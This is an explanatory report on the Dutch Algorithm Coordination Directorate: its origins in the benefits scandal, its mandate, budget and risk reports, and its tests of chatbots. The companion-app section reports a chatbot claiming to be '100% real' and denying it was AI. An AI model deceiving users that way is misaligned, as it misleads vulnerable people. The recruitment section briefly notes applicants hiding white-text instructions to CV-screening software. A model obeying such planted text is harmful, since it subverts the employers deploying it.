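# The Dutch Algorithm Coordination Directorate (DCA) and its AI risk reports

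## Why the directorate was set up, and what powers and money it has

The Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), which calls itself the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight in English, is a unit of the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). Since January 2023 it has tracked the risks of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) across all sectors of Dutch society, published its findings, and brought the country's supervisory bodies together on the subject. The DCA's role is to flag risks, advise and coordinate. The AP carries out investigations, issues orders and imposes fines as the enforcer of privacy law, as it did well before the DCA existed.

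An algorithm is a set of rules by which a computer turns data into a result, such as a list of tax returns to check. Under EU law, software counts as an AI system mainly if it infers an output, such as a film recommendation, from the input it gets. Software that only executes rules people wrote falls outside the definition, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained in *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024). The DCA looks at both kinds of software. Its first risk report, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), covers anything from a single static algorithm to a neural network, as long as it can affect people.

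The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal ground, use no more data than necessary and keep the data accurate. It also gives the AP its power to fine. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. A recruitment system, for instance, must meet strict requirements on risk management, human control and documentation.

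### The childcare benefits scandal

The directorate was set up largely because of a scandal at the Belastingdienst, the Dutch Tax Administration. Its benefits department, Toeslagen, ran the childcare allowance and for years looked for fraud among applicants. Thousands of people were wrongly labelled as fraudsters and ended up in serious trouble, and the affair helped bring down the cabinet, as the IT magazine Computable reported.

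The AP began to investigate after a tip in April 2017 that Toeslagen might be processing the dual nationality of applicants. In July 2020 it concluded that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways. Toeslagen had kept dual nationalities on file without needing them, used nationality to select applications for checks, and used it again when looking for organised fraud. The AP judged both uses of nationality discriminatory. Toeslagen should have deleted the records of dual nationality by January 2014, but according to Computable, its systems still listed 1.4 million people as having dual nationality in May 2018.

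In 2021 the AP imposed three fines for this, totalling €2.75 million. It based them on articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR, which set out the basic principles and legal grounds for processing personal data, and on two articles of the older Dutch privacy act. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the AP had started from the maximum of its third fine category for each violation, then raised two of the fines to the maximum of the fourth because the processing was discriminatory. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, Aleid Wolfsen, then the AP's chair, said the case showed that an algorithm fed with unlawfully processed data had infringed people's right not to be discriminated against.

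A second case concerned the FSV, a register of fraud signals. Between November 2013 and February 2020, the Tax Administration used it to record suspected and proven fraud, and requests for information from other authorities, on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. Staff consulted it when assessing tax returns and benefit claims, building risk models, and deciding on penalties for people in arrears. In April 2022 the AP fined the Tax Administration €3.7 million for six violations, which the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of EU privacy authorities, lists in *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

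| Year | What the AP found | Legal ground | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Toeslagen kept dual nationalities on file | Unlawful processing | €750,000 |
| 2021 | Toeslagen used nationality in risk selection | Unlawful and discriminatory processing | €1 million |
| 2021 | Toeslagen used nationality to trace organised fraud | Unlawful and discriminatory processing | €1 million |
| 2022 | The FSV had no statutory basis | Lawfulness | €1 million |
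| 2022 | Nobody had specified its purpose in advance | Purpose limitation | €750,000 |
| 2022 | It held incorrect and obsolete information | Accuracy | €750,000 |
| 2022 | The data stayed in it far too long | Storage limitation | €250,000 |
| 2022 | Its protection was inadequate | Security | €500,000 |
| 2022 | The Tax Administration waited over a year to consult its internal privacy supervisor | Duty to seek advice in a risk assessment | €450,000 |

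The FSV was closer to a shared list than to anything now sold as AI, and much of the harm came from how staff and other systems used the entries. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government called the AP's verdict harsh and unmistakable and accepted that the Tax Administration needed fundamental improvement.

### A mandate to signal and coordinate

The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 promised an "algorithm supervisor" to guard against opaque, discriminatory and arbitrary algorithms, and set aside money for it at the AP. A year later Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, described its design in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2022). She said it was needed because of the benefits scandal and recruitment algorithms that had shut people out.

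In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners found no legal gaps in the powers of existing supervisors over government algorithms, and advised against a separate body for the time being. Van Huffelen answered that the need for regulation had grown since then. But when her ministry consulted nine supervisors and a wide group of experts in late 2022, many of the experts doubted that one body could supervise all algorithms, because judging a medical or financial system takes knowledge of the sector. They also saw little use in a public complaints desk, since citizens already faced a "jungle" of desks, or in an expensive shared database. They preferred a supervisor that would support the existing ones, and the government chose this model.

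The mandate has three parts:

- **Spotting risks.** The DCA collects signals from supervisors, interest groups and researchers, looks for patterns that cross sectors, and makes the results public, mainly in a periodic risk report. Other bodies then have to act on them. A sector supervisor can open an investigation under its own powers, several can investigate together where the law allows it, and ministries can change their policy.
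- **Improving cooperation.** The DCA asks supervisors what they need from each other, organises meetings, and searches for uses of algorithms that fall between their mandates.
- **Explaining the rules.** Where the norms of several supervisors overlap, the DCA encourages them to agree on one reading and to publish guidance that a small municipality or a start-up can apply. It also advises ministries on new rules, and did so on the AI Act in 2023.

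The DCA received no new legal powers. In February 2023, members of parliament asked whether the AP had a deciding vote when supervisors disagree about an algorithm. Van Huffelen answered in May, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), that it did not. Each supervisor decides how to use its own powers, and the DCA takes over none of them. If a hospital algorithm processes patient data, the health inspectorate and the AP may both have authority over it, and they have to agree between themselves who does what.

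Under the GDPR, the AP can issue warnings, halt data processing, impose an order backed by penalty payments, enforce an order itself, and issue fines, but only when personal data is involved. The DCA's remit is wider, because an algorithm that handles no personal data can still harm people or organisations. The DCA may therefore find a problem that the AP cannot act on under privacy law, and must then interest another supervisor in it. For example, the consumer authority can act when an algorithm misleads buyers.

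The MP Renske Leijten thought this was not enough. In *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023) she observed that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor and would have to function as an "expertise centre", and she argued for real supervision of how algorithms inside government work. The official letters support her first point, since Van Huffelen had described supervisory instruments as something to consider later, probably with new legislation, and with the AI Act as the foundation.

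### Money, staff and leadership

The government set the DCA's budget in advance at €1 million for 2023, €2 million for 2024, €3 million for 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. The directorate had 15 people at its launch, according to Computable, which also quoted critics who thought the money was far too little.

Van Huffelen set out the first doubling on 21 December 2023 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). The extra million was to pay for wider expertise in the team and a standing arrangement for supervisors to pass signals to the DCA. The plans also included public information for people who use algorithms or might be harmed by them, and more work on international standards. Instead of opening its own complaints desk, the DCA would map the existing ones and check whether citizens can find them. The DCA's goals stayed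 the same. At sessions in May 2023, 36 experts had advised it to keep them, partly because they were already ambitious for €2 million.

The AP has separate funding for enforcement. From 2023 the AP received a further €2.61 million a year to supervise algorithms that process personal data, more than two and a half times the DCA's budget in that first year. The consultancy Privacy Company, which worked out scenarios for the ministry in 2022, noted that the DCA's money was also separate from the funding the future AI Act authority would need.

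The AP's total budget is shrinking. Monterie (2026) reported in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the national budget gives the AP €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. The cut is smaller than the previous year's budget had foreseen, but larger cuts follow from 2028 and reduce the total to €49.4 million by 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million. At €3.6 million, the DCA would account for about 6 percent of the AP's 2027 budget.

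That figure has some support outside the AP. A parliamentary inquiry recommended a budget of at least €100 million. Wolfsen welcomed this in Security Management's *Algoritmes en discriminatie hebben hoofdrol in privacytoezicht*, saying the AP could then finally respond properly to all complaints and carry out the necessary investigations. Sandra Molenaar, director of the consumer association Consumentenbond, told Monterie that the planned cuts were incomprehensible at a time of growing data leaks and the rise of AI. In the DCA's sixth risk report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), the AP called on the new cabinet to invest in the capacity of supervisors generally.

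MPs had raised the matter earlier, in an April 2024 debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024). Valize assumed that the DCA had enough money but asked whether it had enough staff, given the upcoming EU laws. Six Dijkstra wanted a well-equipped AP with a real deciding vote instead of costly outside consultants.

The government responded to such doubts in May 2023, when Van Huffelen was asked in the Tweede Kamer whether the AP had the knowledge to check everything. She said it did not have to, because it supervises only data protection, for which it has sufficient expertise, and other supervisors cover their own fields. Her answer fairly describes the system but gives little indication of whether the AP has enough people to handle its own share, and she gave it three years before the cuts.

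Wolfsen, a former mayor of Utrecht, chaired the AP when the DCA started. His successor is Geert Potjewijd, a lawyer whose appointment met resistance because he had defended companies such as TikTok, Uber and Meta in European cases. Privacy groups such as Bits of Freedom think this damages the AP's credibility, while others see the experience as an advantage.

### Working with other supervisors

The main meeting place is the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (SDT), a cooperation platform for digital supervision. Its four members are the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the consumer and competition authority ACM, the financial markets authority AFM and the media authority CvdM. In March 2023 the SDT announced two "chambers", one for online platforms and one for algorithms and AI, both open to non-member supervisors. The algorithm chamber first met in May 2023 and had held ten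 meetings by October 2024, according to the AP.

It is one forum among several. More than twenty inspectorates and other supervisors sit in a separate working group on AI, and Van Huffelen held her own talks in 2023 with seven supervisors: the SDT members, the central bank, the human rights institute and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI). Some warned her that there were getting to be too many consultative bodies. The central bank, the AFM and the RDI also pointed out that they already had long experience with algorithms. The DCA has no deciding vote and cannot instruct other supervisors, so it has to be useful to them. In its first year it surveyed supervisors about the risks they saw and used the answers for its risk reporting.

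The AP works with other European privacy authorities, which set up a joint taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. National supervisors coordinate how they interpret the AI Act through the European AI Board. The DCA's role is to present Dutch findings in international forums and to prepare Dutch supervision for the standards set there.

### The Tax Administration since 2024

The DCA can warn in a risk report that selection models, the algorithms that pick people or files for closer checking, may discriminate. Making a particular organisation open its files and correct its models requires the powers that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has under the GDPR. The Tax Administration runs over a hundred such models, and in mid-2024 the AP intensified its supervision there to achieve a lasting improvement in personal data protection (AP, *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers*, 2026).

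In July 2025 the AP reported on RAM, a system from which staff could freely export personal data. The Tax Administration had used it to distinguish between people by nationality, among other things, and no one has yet produced an objective justification for this. For years the supervisor had no view of the system because the Tax Administration did not report it. In its response to the Tweede Kamer, the government agreed that the Tax Administration should never have used RAM. It added that discriminatory processing does not prove that any taxpayer suffered consequences, and that it wanted to finish examining the spreadsheets before drawing conclusions.

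The AP also examined the selection models in use and found undocumented criteria and missing privacy assessments. For some models, it was unknown whether a human took any real part in the decision. Human involvement matters because article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The European Court of Justice had recently applied the article to automated credit scores. Six Dijkstra told the Tweede Kamer that the state's own lawyer had concluded that opaque risk profiles without a basis in legislation were very probably illegal. In August 2025 the AP therefore asked the Tax Administration for a plan to test its selection tools against article 22 and related rules. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) summarises this request for the responsible state secretary.

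Follow-up is slow, detailed work. For its *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) interviewed 32 people to check whether the Tax Administration had reorganised its privacy staff, as the AP had urged in December 2024. It found real improvement: clearer responsibilities on paper, better contact between the people involved, and yearly privacy targets. It also found that staff had no central store of legal advice, that nobody could say who settles disputes over what the GDPR means, and that there was no overview of the work still needed to comply.

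To test whether a model discriminates by selecting one group too often, the tester has to know who belongs to that group, but the GDPR gives such sensitive data extra protection. In September, Monterie (2026) reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the AP allows the Tax Administration to use sensitive data it already holds lawfully, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and with extra safeguards for the people concerned. The permission covers only the testing plan and is temporary, while the Tax Administration looks for a permanent solution, possibly through experimental legislation. The Tax Administration may not correct a biased model by simply adding the protected characteristic as a factor. The AP also warned that correcting bias can make a model less accurate, and declined to rule on whether other organisations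 may test in the same way.

In a broader check, whose results came out on 11 November 2026, the AP found that the Tax Administration failed on ten of twelve points, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026). The Tax Administration had too few systems to log who looks at which data, could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions made with the help of algorithms, and did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. The AP also wants it to stop putting citizen service numbers in payment references, because anyone who knows a person's number could use it to find out whether that person owes tax.

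## How the risk reports are made and what they found about algorithms in use

The DCA cannot force anyone to disclose their records, so its periodic report, the *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (RAN), relies on what others publish or tell it and on its own tests.

### Sources and editions

The second edition of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, which covers the winter of 2023/24, describes the DCA's method. The DCA drew on analyses by other agencies, its own observations and talks with more than 100 organisations in the Netherlands and abroad. Over 40 percent of the 24 supervisors it surveyed had investigated algorithms in 2023. Few received complaints from citizens, possibly because people often do not know that an algorithm was involved.

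The DCA also follows individual cases. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the dating app Breeze had to change its algorithm so that users with dark skin or a non-Dutch background would appear to others as often as everyone else. Breeze had requested the ruling. In another case, a student suspected that exam software at VU University Amsterdam failed to recognise her face because of her skin colour. The institute found no discrimination because the university showed that she had had no more trouble than other students.

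The DCA tracks worldwide trends with an OECD monitor that collects AI incidents from news articles. The second edition of the risk report reported a tenfold rise in incidents in a year, but that number partly measures how much journalists write about AI. In the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the DCA acknowledged that media reports give an imperfect picture of what goes wrong.

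The DCA is fairly open about the reports' other limits. It makes no predictions, and it stresses risks over benefits because that is its task. In the second edition, it warned of possible errors and omissions and asked readers to email corrections. Later editions add the DCA's own tests, for example of chatbots and a recruitment tool.

An edition usually opens with general developments, covers policy and regulation, and takes up one or more themes in depth.

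| Edition | Date | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2023 | The DCA's work; how well organisations control their algorithms |
| 2 | January 2024 | Generative AI; algorithms at work and in education; a national master plan |
| 3 | Summer 2024 | Information provision; random samples as a check on selection models |
| 4 | 12 February 2025 | Companion and therapy chatbots; AI literacy |
| 5 | 15 July 2025 | Emotion recognition |
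| 6 | Dated February 2026 | Systemic risk; recruitment |

The sixth edition came out on 5 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into risks and discriminatory use of artificial intelligence*. The DCA still calls the RAN half-yearly, but as of early December 2026 there is no sign of a seventh.

### The call for a master plan

By January 2024 the DCA thought the risks had grown over the past year and that efforts to manage them were not keeping up with generative AI. It called for a national master plan in the spirit of the Delta plan, under which the Netherlands built sea defences after the flood of 1953. The plan had five goals for 2030: people who know enough to use AI safely, secure systems, organisations in control of their algorithms, a strong national ecosystem, and international standards. The DCA wanted substantial improvement every year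 and proposed indicators to track it, such as the number of impact assessments, public trust, and the Dutch position in an international index of AI maturity.

More registered applications and fewer reported incidents were meant to indicate that systems were secure. But the Dutch Data Protection Authority also complained that hardly any incidents reached supervisors, and it expected more registration and monitoring to reveal more of them. Better reporting would therefore make the incident indicator worse.

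The government's digitalisation strategy of 4 July 2025 is the closest thing to a master plan so far. AI is one of its pillars, and it aims for wider use of AI in government. The DCA welcomed parts of the strategy but feared that fundamental rights and responsible use would get too little attention. It also criticised the strategy for doing too little for older people, people with less education and people on low incomes, who benefit less from digitalisation.

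### The control ratings

The control ratings (*beheersingsbeeld*) are a table in which the DCA rates how well the Netherlands manages AI on nine points, several of which are also subjects of the master plan. The four possible ratings are on course, needs attention, needs heightened attention, and insufficient progress. The ratings for February 2025 come from *In het kort* (2025), the summary of the fourth edition, and the other two columns come from the sixth edition.

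| Point | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the technology's development | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and managing new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
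| Frameworks and powers for supervision | On course | Attention | Insufficient |
| Usable standards for AI systems | Insufficient | Heightened attention | Insufficient |
| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Insight into incidents and their lessons | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Governance, risk management and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

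Between summer 2025 and the following winter, the number of points rated insufficient rose from two to four. The ratings for supervisory powers and standards fell, while the rating for the national ecosystem improved because of new investment and the planned Dutch "AI factory". Supervision had dropped from the best rating to the worst in a year.

The two falls reflect concrete problems. The Netherlands had missed its deadlines for setting up AI Act supervision, and the AP did not yet know how its preparations for 2026 would be funded. Of about ten expected European standards, only the one for quality management was far enough along for a consultation in autumn 2026.

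Even so, the ratings rest largely on judgment, and the reasons given for them are more useful than the colours. The DCA explains each rating in a sentence or two and gives no thresholds between the steps. It rates public trust "on course", for instance, but describes that trust as fragile. The standard also rises over time, because the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) assumes that AI demands better management every year. A point that stays at "heightened attention" may therefore have improved in absolute terms. The AP also has a stake in the rating for supervision, because it would receive some of the powers and money that it finds lacking.

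### The algorithm register

The Dutch government's website describes the algorithm register as a place where public bodies publish information about the algorithms they use, with a focus on impactful ones, including high-risk AI. According to Compact's *Beyond transparency*, Van Huffelen promised in February 2023 that the register would cover all government algorithms by the end of that year. In November 2023 it held about 190 algorithms. The four largest cities had contributed the most, and many entries were for low- or medium-risk algorithms.

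The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) provides an independent check. The 70 organisations the Court investigated reported 433 AI systems in current or past use, 167 of them experimental. Only 5 percent, or about 22 systems, were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The auditors also saw an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

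In the sixth edition, the DCA also used figures from the non-profit Algorithm Audit to compare the register with an inventory for the AI Act, in which ministries had identified 370 algorithms. The register held 199 entries from ministries and their agencies on 11 July 2025 and 232 on 21 November.

These counts are only loosely comparable, so they do not show that 63 percent of the algorithms are registered. The ministries made their inventory for a law about AI, but the register also includes impactful algorithms that are not AI. Some of the 232 entries may therefore not be among the 370, which would make the real gap larger. The inventory may also include minor tools that matter little to citizens, which would make the gap less serious. Dutch law does little to resolve this. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, found no national act that defines automated administrative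 decisions, and many policy documents with their own definitions or categories. The Court of Audit's figure of 5 percent is more reliable because the Court checked the same set of systems against the register, but it dates from 2024. The newer figures show slow growth, with 33 more entries in about four months.

The quality of the entries varies as well. The police have registered CATCH, their facial recognition system, and CAS, which predicts where crime will occur. The child protection board has added a model that estimates whether young sex offenders will reoffend. But nearly 20 percent of the algorithms registered or updated between June and December 2025 were for secure email or anonymising documents, compared with 15 percent for municipal core tasks in welfare and care. In July 2025, the Dutch government published an entry for a high-risk AI system, still in development, for targeted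 checks on bars and restaurants. The field for an impact assessment was empty, and according to the description, more specific information would follow.

The DCA wants the government to make registration compulsory. Many municipalities have registered no algorithms, and people can hardly challenge a system they do not know about. The DCA expects a legal duty to increase the number of entries and improve their quality. The increase seems likely. However, a duty that applied only to high-risk systems would give organisations more reason to classify their systems as low risk, so someone would have to check the classifications.

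The algorithm framework (*Algoritmekader*), a guide for public bodies, accompanies the register. According to *The Dutch legal framework for algorithms*, it organizes the many existing tools and gives practical guidance for every stage of an algorithm's life. The DCA supports the framework's broad approach, which combines legal requirements with recommended measures, and wants the government to invest more in it.

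### Selection models and random samples

In the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024*, the DCA observed that Dutch organisations were still expanding their use of older kinds of AI, including risk selection in welfare. It proposed random sampling as one check in 2024.

Inspectors who check only the files a model selects learn nothing about the files it passes over, so they cannot tell whether it does better than random selection. If they find errors in 200 of 1,000 files selected by the model and in 190 of 1,000 chosen at random, the model adds almost nothing, while the people it selects bear the burden of the checks. A model that learns from its own selections can also increasingly favour the kinds of files it already selects. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported Algorithm Audit's point that combining different selection methods when re-examining welfare claims helps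 to break tunnel vision and feedback loops.

Random checks also burden people whom nobody had reason to suspect. They can reveal discrimination only if the tester has data on which group each person belongs to.

An accurate algorithm can also change how enforcement works, which the DCA calls "algorithm distortion". Its example is the scan car, which finds parking violations much faster than a warden on foot. If notices still take as long to arrive as before, a driver may get several fines before having a chance to correct the mistake.

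### Emotion recognition

In July 2025, the DCA addressed emotion recognition systems, which infer how someone feels from signals such as facial expression, voice or heart rate. These inferences are unreliable because the same signal can have different causes. A fast heartbeat, for example, can come from fear, joy or climbing stairs.

In the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said the AI Act bans these systems in recruitment partly because their scientific foundations are weak and they risk producing discriminatory results. It also described AI video interviews that analyse a candidate's choice of words, intonation and speaking speed. Candidates may get a lower score because the system has trouble with their accent, regardless of what they say.

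### Recruitment

The DCA's most detailed study of algorithms in use is the recruitment chapter of the sixth edition. Its main argument is that small biases accumulate because candidates must pass a series of automated selections.

Selection starts before anyone applies. Employers increasingly use language models to write job advertisements, and the wording may discourage some people from applying. The DCA's example is an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male CVs to prefer men. That tool assessed candidates, so it shows how a system picks up bias from training data but is weak evidence about advertisements. There is more direct evidence for the next stage, in which platforms show jobs to users. Earlier research found that LinkedIn showed high-status and technical jobs to men sooner than to women with similar profiles.

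Software that screens CVs can reject applicants without anyone reading their CVs, sometimes on criteria as trivial as the file format or a missing link to a LinkedIn profile. Some applicants respond by hiding instructions to the software in white text, and those who did so said they got far more invitations.

Applicants who get through may have to play a game. Applicants for one bus driver's job in the Netherlands first had to spot fish and birds on a screen, and the employer did not consider anyone who refused. A municipality uses a similar game to sort candidates into high, medium and low fit. The supplier claims that the game measures largely innate traits, so a candidate who disagrees with the score gains little by playing again.

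Small disadvantages at each stage can add up to a large one. In a hypothetical four-stage procedure, if a woman's chance of passing each stage is 90 percent of an equally suitable man's, her chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of his. The DCA bases its case that disadvantages accumulate on separate findings about individual stages, and did not follow real candidates through a whole procedure.

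The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ran its own test of transparency. It invented a vacancy for a sales manager and put three fictitious candidates through a commercial assessment, which consisted of three reasoning tests and a questionnaire about behaviour at work. Each candidate received a five-page report that did not mention the job, while the employer received 26 pages with a judgment on every competence. One candidate's report described above-average cognitive skills, but the employer was also shown a profile score of 53 percent and a two out of five for "showing understanding", labelled a "pitfall". The employer also received a ranking of the three candidates, without margins of error or an explanation of how each test had contributed.

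The test shows that a candidate can be unable to contest a judgment because only the employer sees it. The test covered only one tool and three invented people, so it cannot show how common this is or whether the tool discriminates. Testing for discrimination would take many matched profiles and deeper access to the software. Some suppliers sell only to employers with more than 1,000 staff, so a supervisor would need investigative powers for each system.

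The DCA wants employers to ask whether a tool is necessary, to explain the criteria in advance, and to let applicants refuse a game without losing their chance at the job. The GDPR already requires transparency and, for certain automated decisions, meaningful human involvement. From December 2027, certain organisations will also have to carry out a test before they use high-risk AI, as Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt*.

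### Debt collectors

In October 2026 the AP published the results of a sample of debt collection agencies. According to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026), the agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for a debtor's contact details, bank details, business data and social media activity. The AP sees risks of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. Board member Katja Mur pointed out that a collection case can cost people a lot of money and that AI makes mistakes too. The AP therefore wants every important decision to involve a person who can answer for the outcome. The article gives no sample size and mentions no actual victims, so it is better evidence of what agencies do than of how often their use of AI goes wrong.

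### What the cabinet did with the advice

State Secretary Van Marum responded to the fourth edition in a letter to the Tweede Kamer on 21 August 2025. He called the reports a good barometer that helps the cabinet sharpen its policy where needed. On the details, his answers were mixed:

- He accepted the advice to work the coming European standards into the algorithm framework, and also wanted common norms that auditors can use to check government AI.
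- He agreed that organisations need to mature in their use of AI and that civil servants need to understand it better. The framework already contained models for measuring maturity, and the government's digital academy already offered a basic course on generative AI.
- Central government bodies had agreed to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. He was still exploring whether registration should become compulsory.
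- The DCA had asked for more research into chatbots as therapists. He replied that no research specifically on this was under way, though broader work on AI in health care was.

Much of what Van Marum accepted was already happening, so his agreement is weak evidence that the RAN changed anything. The recommendation he most clearly adopted was the advice on European standards. The AP has also had influence outside the RAN, since the government based its December 2023 provisional position on generative AI partly on the AP's advice.

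The DCA made no progress on compulsory registration, which the government had announced in 2022. Later in 2025, the cabinet ended its exploration of compulsory registration by listing what it was already doing instead. It then closed a consultation on algorithmic decisions and administrative law by stressing the importance of transparency, but gave no concrete next steps. In the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called both outcomes missed opportunities and asked the new cabinet to put the duty to register in its coalition agreement.

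## What it has said and done about chatbots and general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT, can perform many tasks. The DCA has tested chatbots built on such models and analysed what could go wrong when a whole society relies on them. The AP has questioned and fined companies that collect personal data for AI.

### Companion and therapy apps

For the February 2025 edition of its risk report, the DCA tested nine chatbot apps. Some were companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner, and others were marketed as improving the user's mental health. The AP did not name the nine apps, but they were among the most popular in the app stores, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025). People worldwide downloaded chatbot apps of all kinds 630 million times in the first eight months of 2024.

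The testers checked whether each chatbot was open and consistent about being AI, how it responded to mental problems, and what it did in a crisis. In the crisis tests, the user hinted at the crisis in words, hinted at it through an action, or stated it outright. *In het kort* says the chatbots hardly ever referred the user to official sources of help. Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025) reported that some reacted dangerously when users described their problems, and that the answers were worse in Dutch than in English. The AP also criticised features that keep users online and can make the apps addictive.

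In an October 2024 conversation, the tester asked a companion app playing a therapist whether it was a person. It replied that it was "100% real" and then denied being a chatbot. The AI Act's requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI did not yet apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned some manipulative and misleading AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

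Testing nine apps was enough to show that popular products lacked a basic safeguard. The test does not show how often real users in a crisis got a bad answer, or whether the apps helped people who were lonely but not in crisis. It is also two years old, and several companies have changed their chatbots since.

The DCA returned to the subject in the sixth edition, which reviews research on children. In a British study, 64 percent of children used AI chatbots, and 71 percent of vulnerable children did. Of the vulnerable group, 23 percent used them because they had nobody else to talk to. Statistics Netherlands found in 2024 that 34 percent of Dutch 12- to 18-year-olds used chatbots. In another study, 27 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted what a companion app told them, compared with 20 percent of those aged 15 to 17. Some apps reward heavy use with video calls or more intimate conversations,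 which the DCA thinks is especially risky for children because they are more sensitive to rewards and approval.

Most of these figures come from abroad, and the DCA did not repeat its own test with child users. It criticises the Dutch government's guideline, which advises parents to keep children off social media until they are 15, for not covering chatbots or companion apps. New school targets on digital skills start in 2027, with a transition period until 2031, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers too slow.

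### The voting-advice experiment

Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the DCA tested whether chatbots could tell voters which party suited them. It used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch voting aids in which users respond to about 30 political statements and see which parties come closest. The DCA built profiles of fictitious voters from these statements, each matching the positions of a particular party. It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, asked each chatbot for the three parties that best suited the voter, and compared the answers with the party the profile was based on.

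The published numbers of profiles differ. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025) gives 200 for each party in parliament, or 3,000 for the 15 parties then represented. The figures would agree if the DCA made 1,500 profiles from each voting aid, but neither article says so. If every chatbot received every profile once, the total was 6,000 or 12,000 queries.

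In over 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot the share was over 80 percent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the total into about 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. If every party had the same number of profiles, a perfect adviser would have put one of these two first in 2 out of 15 cases, or 13 percent.

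The DCA calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, because one party on each side sucks up the voters around it. The chatbots put D66 and the VVD, which are closer to the centre, first much less often. They almost never chose the CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK, even for profiles that matched these parties exactly. Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, suggested that a language model picks whichever party seems a safe choice for the voter's end of the spectrum and has trouble telling similar parties apart. That fits the two main results but does not explain why the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

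The experiment is strong evidence that these chatbots were bad at a simple version of the task. Real voters are harder to match, since they agree with different parties on different issues and care about some issues more than others. They may also ask follow-up questions, or ask about parties without wanting a recommendation. The experiment therefore cannot show how often real voters would get bad advice or how many would follow it. D66 narrowly won the election even though the chatbots seldom put it first, so any effect they had on the result was probably not large.

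A survey published by the University of Amsterdam (2025) gives some idea of how many people might ask:

| Age | Likely to ask AI for voting advice | Might ask | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

These are intentions, but they suggest that the problem mainly concerns younger voters. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that chatbots also favoured certain parties when Danes asked for advice.

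The AP wants providers to make their chatbots refuse such requests, much as they refuse to help build weapons. Providers had said they were taking measures, but the DCA found that these often did not work. It repeated its warning before the 2026 municipal elections. Some researchers would still let chatbots give voters some help. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that voters should not ask a chatbot for a recommendation, but that it can explain difficult terms well. He said study participants without a university degree felt better informed after using one.

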